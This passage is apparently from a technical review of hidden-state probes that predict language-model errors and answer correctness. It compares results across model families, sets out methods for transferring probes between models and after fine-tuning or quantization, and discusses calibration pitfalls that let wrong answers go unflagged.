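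| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three low scores come from the three models with 24 layers and 16 heads. Size can't explain this, because Pythia 1B is between two of them in size and scores 0.246. Trying every layer did not raise their scores to the level of the other models, and neither did using a small nonlinear probe.

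It's much less clear which feature of these models matters. They are the only Pythia sizes with 24 layers and the only ones with 16 heads, so the data cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads. More of either isn't worse in general, since the models with 32 and 36 layers score about 0.21 to 0.24. The learning rate and batch size also varied with model size.

Also, only two of the eight sizes have low scores, since the third low run repeats one of them on slightly different text. Carmichael notes that of the 28 possible pairs of sizes, this pair gives the largest gap in scores, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.036. The p-value overstates the evidence because he did not predict the pair in advance, and anyone who sees the scores first can look for a feature that the two lowest models share. The repeated run is better evidence, because it makes an unlucky training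 run a less likely explanation for the low score at 1.4B.

### When the signal appears and disappears

Pythia's developers also published copies of each model saved during training. Carmichael measured ten of these copies for each of two models with the same width, Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B. The table shows eight of the ten for each model.

| Training step | Pythia 1B, score | Perplexity | Pythia 1.4B, score | Perplexity |
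|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,425 | 0.297 | 1,661 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139 | 0.314 | 136 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 41.0 | 0.254 | 40.3 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B both had a clear signal early in training and lost most of it by step 16,000. Pythia 1B recovered, while Pythia 1.4B ended with a low score despite its lower perplexity. A model can therefore get better at predicting text while a probe adds less information beyond the model's own confidence. Pythia 1.4B's architecture, with 24 layers and 16 heads, evidently doesn't prevent the signal from forming, since the model had the signal early on.

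Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal in one model and preserved it in the other. But at step 64,000, Pythia 1.4B scored 0.214, above the 0.21 that he treats as healthy. If training had stopped there, he would have classified both models as healthy.

The earliest scores may also reflect something different from the later ones. A model with a perplexity above 1,400 can barely predict text, so almost any regularity in the text could help a probe. As the model improves, it may use such regularities in its predictions, which would leave less for a probe to add. A low final score could then mean that the output already reflects what the hidden states contain. The evidence is mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the confidence and norm controls removed 76% of the probe's correlation, more than in any of the 14 models. In Pythia 410M, they removed only 39%, and the correlation before the controls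 was only 0.175.

### Architecture or training recipe

Outside Pythia, the clearest contrast is between two models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 3B, which scored 0.263, and Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 0.091. Carmichael trained seven probes on each with different random starting points, and the lowest Qwen result (0.225) was more than twice the highest Llama result (0.102). All six Qwen 2.5 sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters scored between 0.21 and 0.28, and all four GPT-2 sizes scored about 0.29. Llama 3.2 1B also scored high, at 0.286.

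These models differ in both architecture and training, so comparing models with the same number of layers, heads and dimensions is a better test of the claim in the paper's title, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*.

| Shape | Model | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, 32 heads, width 4,096 | Mistral 7B | 0.313 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | 0.240 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 |
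| 24 layers, 16 heads, width 1,024 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.290 |
| | Pythia 410M | 0.105 |

The number of layers and heads doesn't determine the score by itself. GPT-2 Medium has a high score, but the same combination of layers and heads goes with low scores in Pythia. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models also differ in finer details, such as how they represent token positions and how they split text into tokens.

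Carmichael acknowledges in the paper that the training recipe shifts which configurations lose the signal, so the title is too strong. The evidence supports an effect of architecture within one training recipe, with a different pattern under other recipes. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train models that differ only in depth or only in the number of heads, then repeat the experiment with a second recipe.

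The general effect of model family is also uncertain. A test across 17 models, adjusted for model size, gave a p-value of 0.053, and several families contributed only one or two models.

### Whether a low score means that the signal is absent

Carmichael's checks show that a probe can miss a signal that exists. He trained some probes on Wikipedia text and applied them to C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained others directly on C4.

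| Model | Wikipedia probe on Wikipedia | Wikipedia probe on C4 | C4 probe on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.155 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.191 | −0.029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.159 | −0.046 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.041 | −0.033 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.223 |

The probe trained on Wikipedia shows that Mistral 7B's hidden states on C4 contain a useful direction, yet training on C4 did not find it. Carmichael thinks this is because web text is too varied and gives noisier labels. A researcher who had used only C4 would have concluded that most of these models lack the signal. The low Wikipedia score for Llama 3.2 3B could have a similar cause.

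The amount of training data also matters. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored about 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens per dimension of the hidden state, and 0.215 with 600. Most other models got 350 per dimension. For Llama 3.2 3B, that is more than a million tokens, twice the total that gave the small Qwen model its 0.215, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain Llama's low score. It is a more plausible explanation for Pythia 410M, whose standard budget is about 358,000 tokens, although Carmichael reports that larger budgets didn't fix the low scores.

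### What the score means in use

A high partial correlation brings only a small practical advantage. Carmichael used the probe and output confidence to flag 20% of the tokens each, and counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. Errors flagged by the probe but not by confidence made up 14.5% of all errors for Mistral 7B, compared with 11.6% for Llama 3.2 3B and 12.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

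Flagging tokens at random would also catch some of the errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches a third of all errors, flagging a random 20% of tokens will catch 20% of the remaining two thirds, or about 13% of all errors. For the smallest GPT-2, Carmichael calculates 13.0% for random flags and 14.9% for the probe.

He also applied the Wikipedia probes to medical questions, questions about a passage and TruthfulQA, using instruction-tuned versions of three models. In seven of nine combinations, errors that only the probe caught made up 10.9 to 13.4% of all errors. He did not calculate the random rate for these tasks, so the figures don't establish that the probes helped. Among confidently stated falsehoods on TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57.

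Other tests suggest that the probe responds largely to the structure of the text. GPT-2's Wikipedia probe scored 0.539 on Python code, well above its score on Wikipedia. Carmichael suggests that the probe picks up how predictable closing brackets, indentation and similar features are. That may help to predict token loss without helping to recognise a wrong fact.

### Three small models that answer questions

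Kazei predicts whether the answer to a factual question will be right, which is closer to what most users of a probe want. The experiments, published in November 2026, use instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests. Kazei takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, reduces it to the 16 combinations of its numbers that vary most between questions, and fits a logistic regression to them.

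The baseline is the best of Kazei's four classifiers that do not use the hidden state. These classifiers use a question's words, subject and expected difficulty, along with simple features such as the year it mentions. The table shows accuracy on Kazei's own 784 questions.

| Model | Always predicting the more common outcome | Best classifier without hidden states | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
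| Gemma 2 2B | 68.1% | 88.0% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.4% | 91.8% | 94.3% |

Llama's probe looks twice as good as Qwen's when both are compared with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. Most of that advantage disappears when the baseline is the best classifier that doesn't use hidden states. Llama correctly answered 81% of the questions about facts from before its training cutoff but only 0.2% of those about later facts, so the year in a question is nearly enough to predict whether Llama will answer correctly.

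The models differ much more on two public sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, while Qwen3-1.7B refused 2%. A probe could therefore score well on Llama by predicting refusals, which count as failures. Kazei repeated the test using only the questions each model tried to answer, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Questions | Model | Best classifier without hidden states | Probe | Margin in points |
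|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 79.2% | 3.3 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6% | 82.4% | 20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 69.4% | 9.4 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% | 74.2% | 17.7 |

With refusals included, Llama's margins were 24.9 and 21.3 points, so predicting refusals accounts for only about a sixth of them. Model size isn't a good explanation either, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but its margin on PopQA was 5.8 points with refusals included.

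The margins exaggerate the difference between the probes. On PopQA, the two probes are about equally accurate, at 82 and 79%. Of the 17-point difference in margin, 14 points arise because the question's text predicts Qwen's successes much better than Llama's. Llama's lower baseline therefore explains most of the gap on PopQA, although Kazei argues that it does not explain the gap. On TriviaQA, a little over half of the gap comes from the probe. Llama's hidden states add more to the text on both datasets, but the difference is much smaller for a user who only wants to know how often the probe is right.

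### Carrying the correctness probe to other questions

Kazei also trained a probe on each of the three question sets and tested it unchanged on the other two. The next table gives the probes' average lead, in percentage points, over always guessing the more common outcome.

| Model | Same question set | Other question sets | Share kept | Tests in which the probe beat the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
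| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 15.2 | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | −1.2 | −14% | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 | −7.0 | −54% | 4 of 6 |

A negative share means the probe did worse on average than always giving the same prediction. Gemma's average depends heavily on two results. Its probe trained on Kazei's questions was right on only 38% of PopQA, and its probe trained on TriviaQA was right on 47%, while the constant prediction is right on 80%. In the other four tests, Gemma's probes beat the constant prediction by 8.3 points on average.

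These are accuracies at a fixed cut-off, so they can't distinguish a wrong direction from a change in base rate or scale. Gemma's probe may still have ranked PopQA answers well while scoring nearly all of them too high. AUROC would have shown whether it did.

Llama's result has a different weakness because refusals may explain part of it. The result is compared with always predicting the more common outcome, and refusals again count as failures. Llama refuses often on all three sets, so a probe that predicts refusals could carry over well even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Kazei's test without refusals covers only probes trained and tested on the same set, so it doesn't show how much of the 81% comes from refusals.

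### The factuality-training hypothesis

Kazei suggests that Llama's signal is larger because of its post-training. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. To learn this, a model must internally represent questions it can answer differently from questions it can't, and the training may have strengthened that difference. Kazei found no description of a similar stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma.

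The hypothesis fits Llama's frequent refusals, but no experiment has tested it. Other developers may have done something similar without describing it, and the families also differ in their data, architecture and initial training. A first check would be to compare the probe's results on Llama 3.2 3B before and after instruction tuning. If the base model already showed the large margin, the factuality training could not be the cause.

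### Two verdicts on Llama 3.2 3B

Llama 3.2 3B has the lowest score in Carmichael's comparison of model families and the largest margins in Kazei's, but the two experiments have little in common apart from the model's name.

| | Carmichael | Kazei |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| Text | Wikipedia articles | Factual questions |
| Where the probe reads | Every token | Last token before the answer |
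| Target | Token loss above what confidence predicts | Whether the answer is right |
| Controls | Output confidence and length of the hidden state | Features of the question |
| Input to the probe | The whole hidden state | Its 16 most variable combinations |

Instruction tuning changed Carmichael's scores very little in most models, although it seems the obvious explanation for the difference. The change was between −0.01 and 0.04 for Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and four of five Qwen models, while the score for the fifth, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, rose from 0.215 to 0.312. All of these models had a clear signal before tuning, so they don't show whether tuning could create one in a model that lacks it. Carmichael apparently never measured the Llama version that Kazei used, since the four Llama models listed in his published code are the three base models and the tuned 1B model.

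A separate experiment shows that the two kinds of score can disagree without instruction tuning. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) trained correctness probes for seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions. Carmichael measured the same seven models.

| Model | Carmichael's score | Correctness probe, AUROC | Output confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.382 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
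| GPT-2 XL | 0.296 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.291 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.288 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.240 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | 0.668 | 0.711 |

There is no sign that a high score on token loss goes with a good correctness probe. Pythia 160M has Carmichael's highest score on token loss but the worst correctness probe, while Pythia 1.4B has the best probe and one of his low scores. Both are base models. The individual AUROCs are rough, because Pythia 160M answered only 48 questions correctly and Roy and colleagues report results from the best layer and token position for each model. Their text and table also disagree about some of the gaps between probe and confidence.

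The difference in targets probably explains much of this. Most tokens in a Wikipedia article don't state the answer to a factual question, and a high loss often means only that the writer chose a different word from the one the model predicted. A model's hidden states could contain little extra information about such choices and still distinguish familiar facts from unfamiliar ones.

Different controls may explain the rest. Carmichael controls for output confidence, while Kazei controls for information in the question but not for confidence. Llama's correctness probe could therefore be accurate mainly because it recovers information that is also in the next-token probabilities. Pythia 1.4B fits this explanation, since output confidence predicts its correctness slightly better than the probe does. But confidence also predicts correctness better than the probe on Pythia 6.9B, by a wider margin,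 even though that model has a good score. Neither comparison shows whether combining the probe and confidence would work better than using either alone.

The two probes may use different parts of the hidden state. In GPT-2, the direction that Carmichael's probe finds is almost perpendicular to the directions in which hidden states vary most. Kazei's compression keeps only those high-variance directions, so it would discard most of such a signal. The ranking of models can therefore depend on which internal quantities a researcher chooses. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same procedure to two newer models and found a related difference. Lookback Lens, a method based on the model's attention patterns, had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.91 on Qwen 3.5-9B and 0.92 to 0.97 on Gemma 4 E4B.

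A fairly small experiment could settle the conflict over Llama by training Kazei's probe on both versions of Llama 3.2 3B and adding output confidence to the baselines. If the probe no longer beat the baselines, both papers could be right, because the hidden states would predict correctness well but add little to output confidence. If it still beat them, Carmichael's score would be a poor guide to whether a correctness probe is worth building for that model.

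## Reusing a probe on another model or after an update

A probe trained on one model may not work on another, even if both have a clear correctness signal. Each of the probe's weights applies to a particular dimension of the first model's hidden states, and the same dimension in the other model holds different information.

### Why the weights do not carry over

The simplest obstacle is hidden-state size. A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, but Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states have only 2,048 numbers, so the product w·h is undefined. Models also differ in depth, so layer 25 is near the end of a 28-layer model but less than a third of the way through an 80-layer one.

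A probe doesn't carry over just because two models' hidden states are the same size. Nothing in training ties a position in the hidden state to a particular meaning. Suppose someone swapped the first two numbers of every hidden state and made the matching swap in all the weight matrices. The model would write the same text, but an old probe would apply two of its weights to the wrong numbers. Models trained from different random starting weights differ by far more than one swap.

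A rotation shows how much damage this can do. In the earlier example with hidden states of two numbers, a quarter turn lowered the old probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.5. For a turn through any angle θ, the formula is

AUROC = Φ(√2 cos θ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. After a half turn the AUROC is 0.08, so the probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round.

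*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested probes moved unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. On multiple-choice questions, the moved probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.97 for probes tested on the model they were trained on. Individual results for the moved probes ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, as one might expect if the old probe's direction lay at an arbitrary angle to the new one's.

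### Describing a question by its angles to shared examples

A rotation changes every coordinate but leaves the angles between hidden states alone. Bakker and Louizos therefore describe each question by its angles to a fixed set of example questions, called anchors. The method works as follows:

1. Pick 300 training questions at random as anchors.
2. Run the source model on each anchor, save the last prompt token's hidden state after every layer, and join these into one long vector. For Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
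3. Build the same kind of vector for every other question and compute its angle to each anchor's vector, arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)). The question now has 300 numbers, one per anchor.
4. Train a linear probe on these angles with labels from the source model, then freeze it.
5. Run the target model on the same anchors, without labels. Compute the angles for new questions inside the target model and give them to the frozen probe.

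When there are several source models, Bakker and Louizos choose which probe to reuse by scoring each one on the other source models' validation data and taking the one with the best average. They call this "calibration", although it does not adjust any probabilities.

A small example with three anchors shows why this works. Each hidden state has two numbers in model A and three in model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
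|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Anchor 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −2, 0) |
| New question | (1, 1) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Angles to the three anchors | 45°, 45°, 135° | 45°, 45°, 135° |

The angles are the same in both models, although the models differ in width, direction and scale. Suppose the probe trained on model A subtracts the angle to anchor 1 from the angle to anchor 3, divides the result by 45° and applies the sigmoid. The sigmoid's input is 2 in both models, so both get a score of 0.88.

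The angles in real models agree only roughly. If model B's angles were 60°, 50° and 110°, the total would be 1.1 and the score 0.75. A question on the other side, with angles of 110°, 50° and 60°, would score 0.25 instead of 0.12. The two questions would still rank in the same order, but their probabilities would change.

When all the layers are joined, the user doesn't have to match layers between models. Accuracy was about the same when anchored probes read a single well-chosen layer instead.

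### What transferred and what did not

The test closest to this report's subject used four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote solutions to competition problems from MATH, and the probe used the average hidden state over the first 128 tokens to predict whether the finished solution would be correct. The other tasks were to predict which of two answer options is true and whether a separate safety model would label a response unsafe. The table gives AUROCs averaged over target models.

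| Task | Ordinary probe, trained on the target | Anchored probe, trained on the target | Anchored probe, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, solution will be right | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| TruthfulQA, which option is true | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, which option is true | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ (science questions), which option is true | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails, unsafe response | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
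| Toxic-chat, unsafe response | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

On MATH-500, a probe trained without any labelled solutions from the target model ranked that model's solutions as well as an ordinary probe trained on 2,000 of them. The choice of source mattered somewhat, since the average over all sources was 0.752. The transferred probe also worked across datasets. When it was trained on MATH and applied to another model's GSM8K solutions, its AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary MATH probe applied to GSM8K solutions from the same model it was trained on.

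The MATH experiment has only one solution per problem, so the probe may mostly track difficulty. That would help it carry over, because problems that are hard for one model are often hard for others. A classifier that reads only the problem's text would also work unchanged on a new model. Bakker and Louizos don't include one, so we don't know how much of the 0.780 requires hidden states.

Results on the option tasks need even more careful interpretation, because the probe predicts which option is true, not whether the model will choose it. A probe could do well just by detecting the choice the model is about to make. With two options, the AUROC of such a probe would roughly equal the model's accuracy, which averaged 69% on TruthfulQA, 87% on MMLU and 96% on SciQ. The transferred probes' AUROCs rise in the same order. Across 36 combinations of target model and dataset, the model's accuracy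 and the transferred probe's AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.98.

Llama-3.2-3B shows the problem most clearly. It chose the true TruthfulQA option 56% of the time, and probes from the other five models averaged an AUROC of 0.46 on it, although its own probe did well. In a test of three sizes of Llama on MMLU, however, a probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored higher on the 70-billion-parameter model (0.95) than on the model it was trained on (0.68). Bakker and Louizos suggest that features used by the small model remain predictive in the large one. Another explanation, which they don't test, is that the probe detects the model's preferred option in both, and the large model's preference is usually right. If so, the information that distinguishes the true option from the chosen one, which a correctness probe needs most, does not transfer.

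Transfer can also fail on a strong model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the selected MATH probe had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing, while an anchored probe trained on that model reached 0.787. Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS-20B was the only mixture of experts among these models, but they can't tell whether that or another difference caused the failure. For example, the probe averages over tokens that each model wrote, and GPT-OSS-20B may open its reasoning in a different style from the four source models.

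They also tried to predict such failures without labels. On the safety tasks, the agreement between two models' anchor angles had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with AUROC after transfer, and the interval included zero. A team without labelled answers from the new model therefore can't tell whether a transfer will turn out like the MATH average or like GPT-OSS-20B.

### A good ranking with the wrong probabilities

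All these figures measure ranking, and the transferred probabilities can still be wrong.

Different base rates alone could cause large errors. In the MATH experiment, Qwen3-4B solved about 85% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B about 43%. If a probe were calibrated on Qwen3-4B and the models differed only in base rate, a score of 0.9 would correspond to about a 0.54 probability of a correct answer on Llama-3.1-8B.

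An experiment that replaced the linear probes with small neural networks showed that the anchored angles also vary in scale between models. On the two safety datasets, the networks' scores saturated on new models, and their AUROCs averaged 0.58 and 0.63. Standardising the angles with the target model's own anchors, which needs no labels, raised these averages to 0.77 and 0.78. The same step changed the linear probes' AUROC by at most about 0.01, but AUROC does not change when all scores shift equally.

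Small differences in AUROC can also matter at a strict threshold. With the threshold set so that 10% of wrong MATH-500 solutions pass, the transferred probe accepted 39% of the right ones, while the anchored probe trained on the target model accepted 49%. Setting that threshold requires labelled solutions from the target model.

### Learning a map or an adapter

Instead of comparing angles, one can fit a matrix that translates one model's hidden states into the other's format. Both models read the same texts, and a regression finds the matrix M and vector c for which h_A ≈ M h_B + c. A probe w trained on model A then works on model B as

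w·h_A ≈ w·(M h_B + c) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c

so its weights on model B are Mᵀw. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives this rule for probes and a different one for steering. A steering vector is a movement in the hidden state, so it needs a map from A to B, while a probe needs the map from B back to A. Fitting M requires no correctness labels.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to translated states from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Those two models are closely related and were trained on the same text. Results were less encouraging for unrelated models in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), where maps between a Qwen and a Llama model let each answer MMLU questions through the other's output matrix, but only near the top of the network.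 Moving one layer further down lowered accuracy from 70% to 67% when mapping one way and from 58% to zero the other way. Writing an answer is a harder test than probing, which needs the map to preserve only one direction in the model's states. Still, many correctness probes read middle layers, where these maps failed.

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) presents ACT-ViT, a system that learns the translation and the correctness predictor together. It treats the hidden states of a finished answer like an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns and the numbers in each hidden state as colour channels. Pooling shrinks this grid to a fixed size. An adapter, which is a matrix specific to each language model, then converts the hidden states to a common width, and a network shared by all the models predicts whether the answer is right.

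ACT-ViT was designed to use many positions at once because the best position for a single-position probe can differ between models. On questions about films, the best position for Mistral-7B was layer 14 at the first answer token. Using that position on Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B lowered AUROC by about 0.07 compared with using each model's own best position.

To add a new model, Bar-Shalom and colleagues freeze the shared network and train only the new adapter, and they report better results than ordinary probes. The adapter learns from labelled answers by the new model, so unlike anchors, the method can't start without labels. The method also reads the answer's tokens, which makes it more suitable for checking finished answers than for saving computation.

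*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports a later test of ACT-ViT on a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, using questions about passages. The AUROC was 0.828 when no question appeared in both training and test data, and 0.868 when answers to the same question could appear in both. Among answers to the same question, the AUROC was 0.819, so ACT-ViT detects more than question difficulty there. The test didn't cover moving ACT-ViT to a new model.

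### Models that share an ancestor

Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same internal representations, so an ordinary probe trained on one is more likely to work on another. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* on three variants of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned version and a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained linear probes to recognise which numbered step of a solution the model had just finished, then applied them unchanged to the other variants.

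At the best layer, accuracy was above 0.9 for nearly all pairs. Averaged over layers, it ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, depending on the step and the pair. These figures somewhat overstate the probes' performance, because each probe separates one step from all the others and most states don't belong to that step, but the probes clearly retained much of their information without anchors or maps.

In the same study, Sun and colleagues trained a predictor of whether the final answer would be right, using hidden states from the end of the reasoning. They tested it on other data but not on other models. Its AUROC was 0.87 on GSM8K, 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. When the prompt no longer asked for numbered steps, its AUROC on GSM8K fell to 0.60, while the step probes still had best-layer accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93. Probes for a model's progress through a solution therefore carry over much more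 easily than predictors of whether its answer will be right.

### Fine-tuning and quantization

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how routine model updates affect frozen probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse. They were linear probes on the last prompt token, like many of the correctness probes above, although none predicted correctness. Duan trained them at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them after up to twelve updates.

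Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, which can later be merged into the original weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. Each combination of probe, layer and update counts once in the table.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
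| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and here it also mostly preserved the directions the probes use. Results also varied by type of probe. Across all updates, 57% of the results for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8% for refusal.

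Even refusal probes can get worse after a model is updated. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of answering and refusing, and ordinary refusal probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC on average. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.04. Anchored probes that used one layer did worse than ordinary ones on the 7-billion-parameter model, so the protection may come more from combining layers than from the anchors. Bakker and Louizos didn't test an ordinary probe on the same six layers, which would have separated the two effects.

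The frozen probes got worse mostly because the updates changed the direction that encodes correctness, not because the information was lost. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases tested. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran both versions of the model on the same prompts, fitted a matrix that maps the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped states.

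This repaired all 111 combinations that needed it, though by a lenient standard, since a probe only had to recover half its lost AUROC or exceed 0.70. The averages are more convincing. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair should be easier here than between unrelated models because the old and new versions share an architecture and most of their training. It restores the probe's ranking of examples but can't account for a change in the model's accuracy, so a repaired correctness probe still needs a calibration check.

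### Retraining, recalibrating or transferring

A sample of labelled answers from the new or updated model shows which remedy fits.

| Result on the new model | Likely mismatch | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC as before, scores match observed accuracy | None | Keep the probe |
| AUROC as before, scores too high, too low or too extreme | Base rate or scale | Recalibrate |
| AUROC lower, but a new probe restores it | Direction | Realign after an update; otherwise retrain or use anchors |
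| AUROC lower, and a new probe is no better | Little readable signal, as in some model families | Use output confidence or another method |

Without labels, the only option is to transfer an existing probe. An anchored probe or, after fine-tuning, a frozen probe with a fitted map can help decide which answers a person should check first. It should not trigger automatic stopping or abstention, because users would have no way to detect a failure like the one on GPT-OSS-20B. The checked answers can serve as the first labels if some are chosen at random rather than by score.

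About a hundred labelled answers from the new or updated model can show whether a probe has failed completely. If half the answers are wrong and the probe's true AUROC is 0.78, the estimate will usually fall within about 0.09 of that, which is close enough to distinguish 0.78 from 0.52 but not from 0.82. The same answers give a rough estimate of how often the model is right, so a team can adjust the probe's scores for the new base rate if it still ranks answers well.

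With a few hundred labels, training a new probe becomes a reasonable alternative to transferring an old one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed about 160 questions to train a robust trivia probe, so transfer may save little labelling on simple factual questions. It saves more when each label is expensive, for example when an expert must grade a long solution, or when a probe needs thousands of examples. A reasonable test is to train a simple probe on some of the labels, compare it with the transferred probe on the rest, and apply Platt scaling to whichever is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

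With a thousand or more labels, training a new probe is usually better than reusing the old one. The new probe can use information specific to the new model, and its layer can be chosen again from scratch. Calibration needs some labels that were not used in training, ideally from at least 200 right and 200 wrong answers.

When a model is updated, the type of change determines how much to check the probe before reusing it. Duan's results justify a spot check after quantization and a full test after any fine-tuning, even if it is unrelated to what the probe predicts.

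## Errors and settings in which the probes fail

A probe can be well calibrated on the model it was trained on and still give high scores to most of that model's wrong answers. It can also stop working when the questions change, even if the model stays the same.

### Missed errors behind good calibration

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, published in October 2026, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues studied which errors a calibrated probe misses. The probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states from two of the model's layers at each reasoning step and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The researchers ran the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, nearly always four times each. About 20% of the smaller model's answers and 17% of the larger model's were wrong.

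At the last step, the probe's ECE was 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger one, and its AUROC was 0.81 for both. A classifier that used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The probe did better than this classifier on both models, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

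Despite the good calibration, more than three quarters of the larger model's wrong answers scored 0.5 or higher. This can happen because right answers outnumber wrong ones by almost five to one. If 100 answers score 0.8 and 20 of them are wrong, the score is well calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 lets all 20 through. An operator would see a reliability plot close to the diagonal and few alarms, so detecting the problem requires counting how many labelled wrong answers pass the threshold. A higher threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones.

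Pooling different tasks can hide errors too. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses one model's hidden states to detect unsupported claims in other models' answers. Across all tasks, 34.9% of answers contained such claims and the probe was well calibrated, but its calibration error on individual tasks reached 0.121. For two models with error rates near 10%, its F1 score was only 0.40. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that are flagged, and its maximum is 1. The arithmetic probe that was miscalibrated on AIME had a similar problem. A separate reliability plot for each task and model reveals the problem, if each plot has enough labelled answers.

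### Three kinds of failure

Subhnil and colleagues then sorted the wrong attempts by whether the model could still have reached the right answer. They cut each attempt at many points, starting with the bare question, and had the model continue from each point 8 or 16 times. This gives three kinds of failure:

- Beyond the model's ability: at most 10% of the continuations succeeded from any point.
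- Lost at one step: more than 10% succeeded from some point, but never again after a certain step. An example is a sound solution with a sign error that the model then builds on.
- Recoverable: more than 10% still succeeded from the last point tested, so another attempt could well have worked.

The table counts a failure as missed if the probe gave it a final score of at least 0.5.

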